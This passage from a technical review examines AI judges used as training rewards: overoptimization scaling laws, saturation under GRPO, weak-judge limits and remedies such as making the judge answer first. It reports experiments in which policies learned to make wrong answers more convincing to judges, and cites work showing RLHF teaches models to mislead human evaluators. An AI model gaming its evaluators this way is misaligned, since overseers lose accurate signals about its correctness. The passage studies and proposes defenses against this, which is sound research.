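| 0 | 1% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 5% | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 16% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 38% | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 64% | 5.7 | 7.6 |

Quality improves at first, because good answers replace ordinary ones. Then hollow answers replace the good ones, and quality falls below its starting point. The judge's average score rises throughout, and by the last row it is 1.9 points too high.

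In this model, the average error changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the judge's error and its score across the policy's current answers. A constant offset has zero covariance with the score, so it does no harm. If the error varies from answer to answer, the covariance is usually positive, because the error is part of the score.

### True scores that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall using models that are now several generations old. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

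They did this by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. To measure how far the result had moved from the starting policy, they used the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability/starting probability) over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling it is

log n − (n − 1)/n

so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of 5.9. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

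best-of-n: d × (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β·log d)

Here α reflects how much the policy gains from optimisation, and β how quickly the gains turn into losses. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

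Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger policy didn't overoptimise more than a smaller one. A penalty on KL divergence worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance.

Random error in the reward can't explain the fall. If the reward is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of reward brings on average

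var(quality) / ( var(quality) + var(noise) )

points of quality. With variances of 1 and 0.5, two thirds of each point is real, so progress is slower than it looks but never reverses. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where its scores become a poorer guide to quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

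### More labels help slowly

A reward model trained on more comparisons can withstand more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The reason for the logarithm is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of those answers is expected to beat the average by at most σ√(2·log 2M), and comparisons reveal nothing about answers they don't include. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million therefore raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The limit on KL divergence should also grow no faster than log M.

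Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, and best-of-n sampling to choose from up to 8,192 answers. They used no human preferences and trained no policy. For the smallest reward model, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, but one without the square root explained 99.0%. The evidence for the square root was clearer for the larger reward models.

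These laws cover only part of the problem with a frozen judge, because they measure how far a reward model departs from its labeller, whose labels count as correct by definition. If the labeller is an AI judge, more labels make the reward model copy the judge more closely, including its biases. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels may also differ from what people want, and that their experiments can't capture this. When the judge scores outputs directly, there is no reward model to depart from it, so the only errors are the judge's own.

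### A policy that learned to convince its judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured those errors on school mathematics questions with known answers from the GSM8K data set. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question and then judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou paired accepted and rejected answers to the same question for DPO training. Zhou ran two rounds of this, repeated the experiment three times, and checked the results against the known answers, which were not used in training.

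On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20.

The model judged itself, so the judge also changed during training and might just have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original model and had it judge wrong answers from before and after training. In a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. The policy had learned to make its wrong answers more convincing to the original model. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average after training than before, so padding doesn't explain the increase.

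Zhou also ran the same algorithm, DPO, with a reward based on whether the answer matched the known one. The gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy then stayed almost the same, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points. The judge's scores, rather than DPO, therefore caused the problem.

### How large the gap can get

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. As in the Rogan–Gladen correction, the pass rate is a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f. Subtracting a gives

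gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. Before training, the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. After training, it was 0.735, close to its maximum of about 0.80. Most of the gap existed before training because the judge already accepted nearly two thirds of wrong answers.

The bound is little more than the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%, but it shows where a policy has room to exploit its judge. When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84%, so the gap could be at most 0.16, and the observed gap was 0.09. After that training, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were far fewer of them.

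In the main experiment, Zhou lowered the model's accuracy to create room for error without changing the task or the judge. Zhou turned off the model's reasoning and told it to return only a final answer and a short trace in a fixed format, so it failed most problems that it could otherwise solve.

A policy can have as much room for error without this restriction if its problems are hard enough. With reasoning allowed, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and judged them itself. For a single program, its approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. Choosing the program it rated highest out of 16 widened the gap to 59 points, but raised the share that passed the tests only from 27% to 29%.

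The effect doesn't always occur, though. When Gemma 3 12B was both policy and judge, the pass rate rose without better accuracy in only three of five runs.

### Why three judges accepted the same errors

A policy might learn the quirks of one judge without fooling others. Zhou tested this by having other models judge the wrong answers:

| Judge | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
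|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma together | 44% | 55% |

The last row counts only answers that all three judges accepted. It comes from the mildest of the three runs, and the average after training was 65%.

If the three judges' errors were independent, all three would accept 47% of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). The actual figure is 8 points higher because the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. But most of the problem is that each judge accepts so many wrong answers that requiring a unanimous vote would reject too few even if their errors were independent.

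Zhou suggests that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Training makes wrong answers look more plausible, so every judge becomes more likely to accept them. A voting rule in which more votes in favour always help an answer can't solve this, because it will accept any answer that convinces every judge.

Training with the panel as the reward taught the policy to satisfy all three judges at once, and their joint acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that training, rose from 56% to 85%. Training against a separate Llama judge, which is closer to how a developer would use a frozen judge, still left a gap of 0.40.

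### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer itself and reject the policy's answer if in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout.

A judge that solves a problem independently, and accepts only matching answers, accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This judge could solve about 93% of them, so the limit was about 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, so the judge wasn't working independently when told to recompute. It was probably letting the policy's answer guide its own.

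The remedy also worked as a reward. Zhou hid the policy's answer from the judge until the judge had solved the problem, and rewarded the policy when the two answers matched. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

The method needs a judge that can solve the problems. The suppressed reasoning made this requirement unusually easy to meet, since the judge solved 93% of the problems and the policy only 21%. On the coding problems, having an 8B judge answer first reduced the gap for the best of 16 programs from 0.38 to 0.23. With a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 0.59 to 0.64. Zhou's version also needs a final answer that a program can compare, which a letter or an essay doesn't have.

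### A frozen reward that stayed accurate

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a better result for a frozen judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with a judge of about 26 billion parameters. The judge reads a solution without the reference answer and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. They calibrated the judge by fitting two parameters to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. They then froze the judge and its calibration.

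The policy wrote 25,600 answers over 100 training steps. The researchers measured calibration by grouping these answers by score and averaging the gap between the judge's probabilities and the share of answers that were correct in each group. The average gap was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same base model. The policy's accuracy on test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and a policy trained on the answer key reached 76.9%.

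The 0.141 doesn't mean that the policy exploited the other judge, which Agnihotri and Kapoor had also calibrated on the same labels and frozen. Throughout training, that judge scored answers on average 0.09 to 0.13 below their true accuracy, while the better judge scored them 0.04 to 0.06 below. The policy trained on the other judge also improved, to 75.5%. The policies therefore exploited neither frozen judge in 100 steps, but without a run that used an uncalibrated judge, we can't tell whether calibration helped prevent this.

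A judge has little room to overrate a policy that solves most of its problems. The researchers therefore also trained for 50 steps on 1,758 hard problems, where only 17% of the policy's answers were correct and the judge could overrate it by up to 0.83. The judge was overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but the share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10%.

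The main difference from Zhou's experiment seems to be how good the judge was at the start. A judge that rarely accepts wrong answers gives the policy few rewarded mistakes to learn from. Zhou proposes a risk score that multiplies the policy's error rate by the share of wrong answers the judge initially accepts. The score is 0.79 × 0.65 = 0.51 for the self-play run and roughly 0.83 × 0.10 = 0.08 for the hard problems.

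This is encouraging, but it comes from one run per reward, on mathematics only, with a judge about 15 times the size of the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, the company that built the judge. A longer run might still expose errors in the judge that 100 steps didn't.

### Six rounds of revision

In their study of judge upgrades, Zhang and Yang also tested whether repeated revision would exploit a judge's quirks. A model from another family revised 40 research proposals six times each, using feedback from a judge that had no memory of earlier rounds. For 20 proposals, the researchers compared the results with generic revisions that didn't use the feedback, and had judges from a different family score both.

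The revised proposals improved by 0.30 standard deviations when the judge scored them afresh, but the researchers found no sign that the gain depended on the particular judge. Their data rule out a judge-specific gain of 0.26 standard deviations or more, but not one of 0.10 to 0.25.

| Experiment | What changed | Room for error | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
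| Zhou, self-play | Policy weights, two rounds | 79% of answers wrong | 65% | Acceptance rose to 89% |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, hard problems | Policy weights, 50 steps | 83% of answers wrong | About 10% | Acceptance stayed at 9–10% |
| Zhang and Yang | Text of 40 proposals, six rounds | Not measured | Not measured | No judge-specific gain found |

The revision test put far less pressure on the judge than training does. Nobody updated the reviser's weights, so it couldn't carry a successful trick from one proposal to the next. A policy in training does this over thousands of answers. The null result is therefore reassuring for people who use a judge to improve a few drafts, but it provides little evidence about using the judge as a reward.

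Training for open-ended chat may resemble Zhou's conditions more than Agnihotri and Kapoor's, because the judge has no definite answer to check and must rely more on how convincing a reply is. Neither experiment tested this.

### Whether moving errors are harder to exploit

Defenders of human raters could argue that drift offers some protection. A policy needs many consistent rewards to learn a bad behavior, and raters whose errors keep changing may not give them.

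Whether this works depends on what changes. A change in severity doesn't affect the policy's incentives, and the repeated ratings by 63 researchers suggested that human drift is mostly a change in severity.

Changes in what raters value could make their errors harder to exploit. Suppose flattery makes an answer worse by 0.4 points, but susceptible raters score it 1 point too high. If raters are always susceptible, flattery gains the policy 0.6 points. If they are susceptible half the time, it still gains 0.1 points on average, so the policy learns the habit more slowly. If they are susceptible a third of the time, it loses about 0.07 points on average, and the policy drops it. Changing errors therefore protect against exploitation only if they mostly cancel out over the training period. In this example, a habit that didn't lower quality would never lose the policy points.

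The usual training loop also limits the benefit of a frozen judge. Between rounds of labelling, the policy trains on a frozen reward model, so a change in the raters doesn't affect the policy until a new reward model is trained on their labels.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives an idea of what those new reward models are worth. Suppose a developer replaces the reward model k times at equal intervals, so that the policy moves a distance of d/k with each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

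k × (d/k) × ( α − β·log(d/k) ) = d × ( α − β·log d + β·log k )

Refreshing the reward model therefore adds β·d·log k, or about 1.6·β·d with five reward models. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, and they expect the formula to fail when the intervals become very short.

The benefit in this calculation comes from labelling the policy's new answers, which corrects the reward model where it has become unreliable. The calculation is not evidence for moving errors, because its labeller never changes. A frozen judge could provide the new labels just as well as people could. It would not correct its own errors, and drifting people would correct theirs only if they drifted in the right direction.

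### Training exploits people too

Human raters also have errors that last long enough for a policy to learn. Gao and colleagues mention an early experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Zhou cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and colleagues (2025), as showing that RLHF teaches models to mislead their human evaluators. Zhou also cites work from 2023 which found that both people and the reward models trained on their preferences can prefer a convincing answer to a correct one.

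A preference for convincing answers is unlikely to vary with a rater's mood, and many raters share it, so averaging their ratings would not remove it. Zhou's judges had much the same weakness, so replacing them with people might reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

None of this work compares fixed and drifting raters directly. A researcher could train one policy against a frozen judge and another against a judge with the same average bias but a rubric that changes every week, then check both policies' outputs against known answers. For now, the idea that drift protects human raters from exploitation is a plausible guess with little evidence.

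## Whether a fixed judge can rank answers better than its own

As a policy improves, a frozen judge can stop distinguishing between the policy's answers for two reasons. It may give every answer the top score, even though it could still pick the better one in a direct comparison. Or it may be unable to tell which answer is better, however the developer asks. Mistral-Small 3.2 showed the first problem when it gave 93% of research proposals the same score but still listed more defects in the flawed ones. GPT-4o-mini showed the second on JudgeBench, where it chose the correct answer in only 68% of pairs and often changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped.

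When several answers all get a judge's top score, a finer scale or a direct comparison can help it rank them, provided it can tell which is better. If it can't, it needs outside information.

### When every answer gets top marks

GRPO rescales each answer's score by the average and standard deviation of its group. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from each answer. Here are three groups of eight answers:

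| Judge's scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| All eight answers score 9 | 0 for every answer |
| Seven score 9, one scores 8 | About +0.38 for each 9, −2.65 for the 8 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 | From −1.53 to +1.53 |

In the top row, the policy learns nothing. In the middle row, it gets a strong push away from one answer, which is fine if that answer is worse. But if the judge gave the 8 by mistake and the answer deserved a 9 like the others, the whole signal from this group is an error. Even a mistaken 8.9 would produce the same advantages.

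A scoring error does much less harm when scores are spread out. If the judge gave the best answer in the bottom row an 8 instead of a 9, that answer's advantage would fall from 1.53 to 1.24.

Even rare slips can cause trouble. Suppose all of a policy's answers deserve a 9 and the judge randomly marks 5% of them a point too low. About 66% of groups then have no slip and give no signal, and the signal from the other 34% is all noise. Random slips should cancel out over many groups, but if the judge slips more often on answers with some harmless feature, such as an unusual layout, the policy will learn to avoid that feature.

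Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove what happens when a saturated judge is only part of the reward. In their set-up, a planner model writes out its reasoning about a problem, and a second, frozen model uses it to write the program or answer. The planner's reward is

0.5 × success + 0.5 × judge's score × uplift

where success is 1 if the result passes an automatic check, and uplift is how much the plan raises the second model's success rate compared with having no plan. If the judge gives every plan for a problem the same score c, the expected reward becomes

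0.5 × (1 + c) × success rate with the plan − 0.5 × c × success rate without it

The last term, the judge's score, is the same for every plan, so GRPO removes it and the plans rank exactly as they would by success rate alone.

When Han and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, it gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 plans, so its scores could not rank most of the plans against each other. The planner trained with this judge led to correct programs for about 51.5% of coding problems, compared with 52.3% for a planner trained on the automatic check alone.

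A specially trained reward model worked better, at 54.9%, even though it also stayed fixed while the planner trained. It was trained on sets of plans for the same problem, one sound and the others with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing edge case. On mathematics problems held back from its training, it scored the sound reasoning above the flawed version in 99% of pairs. A fixed rater therefore doesn't have to saturate if it is trained to make fine distinctions. But the flaws in that test were of the same seven types as in its training, so the result doesn't show that it would detect new kinds of mistakes.

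### How much tied rewards matter

A rubric with many criteria gives a judge more ways to separate answers than a single overall score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often answers still receive equal rewards. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, using GRPO with groups of eight answers. A judge decided whether each answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

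In the standard version, the judge considered one criterion per call and wrote a short critique before answering true or false. Between 26% and 38% of answer pairs within a group tied, but only 3% to 8% of groups had eight identical rewards. Some other ways of asking the judge produced far more groups with identical rewards. The table shows the three largest increases, with scores out of 100 from a stronger grader on two tests per subject.

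| Policy, judge and subject | Change to the judging | Groups with no signal | Scores on the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | All criteria in one call | 2.6% → 33.8% | 55.8 → 54.7 and 51.6 → 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, science | All criteria in one call | 4.7% → 25.3% | 37.1 → 33.2 and 30.2 → 30.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | No critique | 6.2% → 38.8% | 26.1 → 26.2 and 32.1 → 32.3 |

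In the last row, more than a third of the groups gave no signal, and the policy was just as good. The researchers counted these groups only in the first 80 steps of one run, so the figures are rough. Still, they suggest that groups with no signal mostly waste computation, at least at this level. Groups in which a small, false difference becomes a large advantage are probably a bigger problem. The losses in the other two rows may also come from putting all the criteria in one call, which made the 3B judge answer "true" too often.

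Zhang and colleagues also had the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. This reduced ties in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the policy scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, by about one point out of 100 on average. With the 3B judge, it scored higher in only three of eight. A finer scale seems to help when the judge is good enough to use it.

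The ratings weren't more accurate than the true-or-false verdicts, though. GPT-OSS-20B's ratings matched those of three stronger models less closely than its verdicts matched theirs, although the two kinds of agreement aren't strictly comparable. A developer who chose between the methods by accuracy alone would have picked the verdicts, even though the ratings trained better policies.

### Choosing what to compare an answer with

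Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that a judge scoring answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between particular pairs. A judge that compares two answers directly can pick the better one even when both deserve the top score.

But comparison can also saturate if the policy always faces the same opponent. For example, a developer might compare each new checkpoint with the model from before training, where the judge prefers the checkpoint with probability σ(the checkpoint's lead in quality).

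| Policy's lead | Win rate | Win rate after improving by another 0.5 | Groups of eight with identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62% | 1% |
| 2 | 88% | 92% | 36% |
| 4 | 98% | 99% | 86% |

The same improvement raises the win rate by 12 points at the start and by less than one point later. At a lead of 4, the developer needs about 14 times as many comparisons to measure the policy's lead as precisely as at a lead of 0, because the number needed is inversely proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. The last column assumes that the verdicts are independent and serve as the reward. Once the policy beats its earlier version almost every time, most groups are eight wins and give no signal.

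The developer can postpone this without changing the judge by choosing a comparison answer about as good as the policy's current answers, such as one from a recent checkpoint or a stronger model. This keeps the win rate near 50%, where it responds most to improvement, but the new win rate can't be compared with the old one.

To connect the two, the developer can have the judge compare the old and new opponents with each other. If the new opponent beats the old one 73% of the time, it leads by 1. If the policy beats the new opponent 62% of the time, the policy leads it by 0.5. The policy's lead over the old opponent is then 1.5, which implies that it would beat the old opponent about 82% of the time. Adding leads this way works only if the judge's preferences fit a single scale of quality. A judge that rewards accuracy in one comparison and friendliness in the next may prefer A to B, B to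 C and C to A, and then the leads don't add up.

The developer can also compare the answers in a group with one another. The opponents then improve along with the policy, so no answer can win just by being better than an obsolete model. But a group of eight contains 28 pairs, and judging each in both orders takes 56 calls instead of eight. Comparing just one member of the group with the other seven takes fewer calls, but the result then depends on which answer is chosen.

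All these methods give the judge harder pairs to decide. Position bias changes the most verdicts on such pairs, and treating conflicting verdicts as ties discards the most verdicts there. Choosing closer opponents therefore solves the problem of scale by relying more on the judge's competence.

### A better policy can get a lower score

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can rank answers in exactly the wrong order when they are beyond its competence.

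Suppose a judge marks a policy's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own answers, 800 of which are right. Two checkpoints of the policy both get those 800 questions right, plus some that the judge gets wrong.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 850 | 900 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 150 | 100 |
| Answers the judge marks as correct | 950 | 900 |

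The later checkpoint is better but gets a lower score because it shares fewer of the judge's mistakes. A perfect policy would score only 800. The ranking reverses completely only if the questions have two possible answers and each policy is right wherever the judge is right.

Real models don't satisfy the second condition exactly, but they come close enough to distort the ranking. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and ranked the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. Llama was right on 79% of the questions. The resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one, though it wasn't fully reversed.

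In Zhou's remedy, the judge solves the problem before it reads the policy's answer. This protects against convincing mistakes when the judge is better than the policy, but once the policy is better, it penalises correct answers that the judge couldn't find.

High agreement with people doesn't rule out such errors. A judge that agrees with the true labels on 85% of answers could overrate one policy by 15 percentage points and underrate another by 15. Without knowing more about its mistakes, a developer could rely on its ranking only for policies more than 30 points apart. For policies 2 points apart, the judge would need to agree with the true labels more than 99% of the time. These are worst cases, and the judge's errors will usually be more similar for two checkpoints of the same policy.

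### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct a judge's average. Dorner and colleagues find that when the judge is no better than the policy, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge scores.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- Each answer is either good or bad, and the judge's verdict also has two values.
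- People label a random sample, and the method uses only the labels and the verdicts, not the content of the answers.
- The judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the policy is. In symbols, 0.5 ≤ judge's accuracy ≤ policy's pass rate.

They first show that n labels combined with unlimited judge scores are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half under these assumptions, so n labels are worth at most 2n.

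A judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the policy can never be right about more than half of the failures it reports. Suppose a policy fails on 100 of 1,000 answers, and the judge makes 100 mistakes in grading them. If the judge catches all 100 failures, its mistakes are all false alarms, so only half of the 200 answers it flags are bad. If it misses ten failures, it catches 90 and its other 90 mistakes are false alarms, so again half of its flags are wrong.

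Before anyone consults the judge, the variance of the true label is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. In the judge's best case, the 800 answers it passes are all good, so they have no variance. The 200 it flags are each equally likely to be good or bad, with a variance of 0.25, which averages to 0.05 over all 1,000 answers. With the judge's help, 100 human labels therefore give as precise an estimate as 0.09/0.05 × 100 = 180 would without it. As failures get rarer, this number approaches 200 but never reaches it, provided the judge stays exactly as accurate as the policy.

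The same arithmetic shows how a frozen judge becomes less useful as the policy improves. The table assumes that the judge assesses 90% of answers correctly however good the policy becomes, and that all its mistakes are false alarms, which is the case where it is most useful.

| Policy's pass rate | Flagged answers that are really bad | 100 human labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 280 |
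| 80% | 67% | 240 |
| 90% | 50% | 180 |
| 95% | 33% | 143 |
| 98% | 17% | 118 |

The judge is the same in every row, but its mistakes matter more as the policy makes fewer. A co-evolving judge could avoid the decline by becoming more accurate, but if it is the same model as the policy and is no better at judging than at answering, it stays at the limit of two.

The savings in practice are usually smaller. On MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that even the best correction would have helped less than doubling the number of labels, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain still fell short of a doubling for the stronger Claude 3.5, but slightly exceeded it for Llama 3 70B. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on the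 judge's accuracy relative to the policy's.

Using crowdworkers instead of a frozen judge doesn't avoid this limit if the crowdworkers are less accurate than the policy. Their labels can still replace at most half of the experts' labels.

The theorem is about measuring a policy, and a judge too weak for that can still be useful for training. If a judge picks the better of two answers 60% of the time and its mistakes are random, training still moves the policy toward better answers on average. EvoLM's 8B policy improved with a 1.7B judge, though the judge had help from rubrics. The risk is that the judge's mistakes are systematic, in which case the policy learns to exploit them.

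### When checking is easier than answering

The usual reply is that a judge can recognise a good answer without being able to write one. Dorner and colleagues accept this as an exception to their limit. If judging is easy enough that the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

The best recent evidence comes from mathematics. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote 352 questions and answered one another's. The model that wrote a question could claim that an answer had a specific error, such as a step that doesn't follow. The two models could debate the claim for up to five turns each, and an adjudicator then decided only whether the alleged error was real.

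People with advanced degrees settled the claims on which a panel of models disagreed. When a single model settled them instead, even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agreed with most of the human verdicts. The final rankings of the eight models barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.98. GPT-3.5 was by far the weakest at answering the questions, so in this setting a weak judge ranked much stronger models correctly.

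But the judge relied on another model to find and explain each error, and a wrong answer counted as correct if nobody pointed out the error. In 4% of pairs of surviving answers to the same question, the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The eight models also differed so much in ability that a fair number of wrong verdicts wouldn't have changed their order. Checkpoints from neighbouring weeks of training would be much harder to rank.

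Marro and colleagues also compared how well each model criticised answers with how well it answered, using GPT-5.4 as the reference. Depending on the model, critiques agreed with the reference 88% to 96% of the time, while the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. Checking was therefore far easier than answering for the weak models, though part of the difference comes from the format, since a yes-or-no verdict is much easier to get right by luck than an open answer. The strongest model answered correctly 99% of the time, so a critic that is right 96% of the time would make about four times as many mistakes as that model. A judge that checks better than it answers can therefore still make more mistakes when checking than the policy makes when answering.

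Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Zhou's judge could solve nearly all the mathematics problems by itself, but it accepted most of the wrong answers unless it had to write down its own answer first.

A reference answer reduces the judge's task to matching, as in EvoLM's mathematics rubrics that state the result. Tools can have a similar effect, since a judge that can run a program's tests no longer has to predict whether the program works. In both cases, the judge's weakness matters less because the knowledge comes from outside, but someone has to supply it for every question. A wrong reference answer or an incomplete set of tests is a fixed error that the policy can exploit.

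The claim that a detailed rubric makes up for a weak judge is mostly an assumption for open-ended answers. Zhang and colleagues trained medical and scientific policies that were smaller than the judges, so their experiments don't test it. EvoLM's small judge was unreliable on health and research questions, even with rubrics trained for it. Marro and colleagues limit their claim to fields where a wrong answer contains an error that someone can point to and check. They leave open whether it extends to ethics, creative writing or policy analysis, where one essay can be worse than another without containing such an error.

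Before relying on a judge to rank answers that are better than its own, a developer can test whether it can. Experts choose pairs of strong answers in which they find one clearly better, and the judge compares each pair with and without the rubric. If the judge does little better than chance even with the rubric, a finer rating scale or a comparison answer closer in quality won't help.
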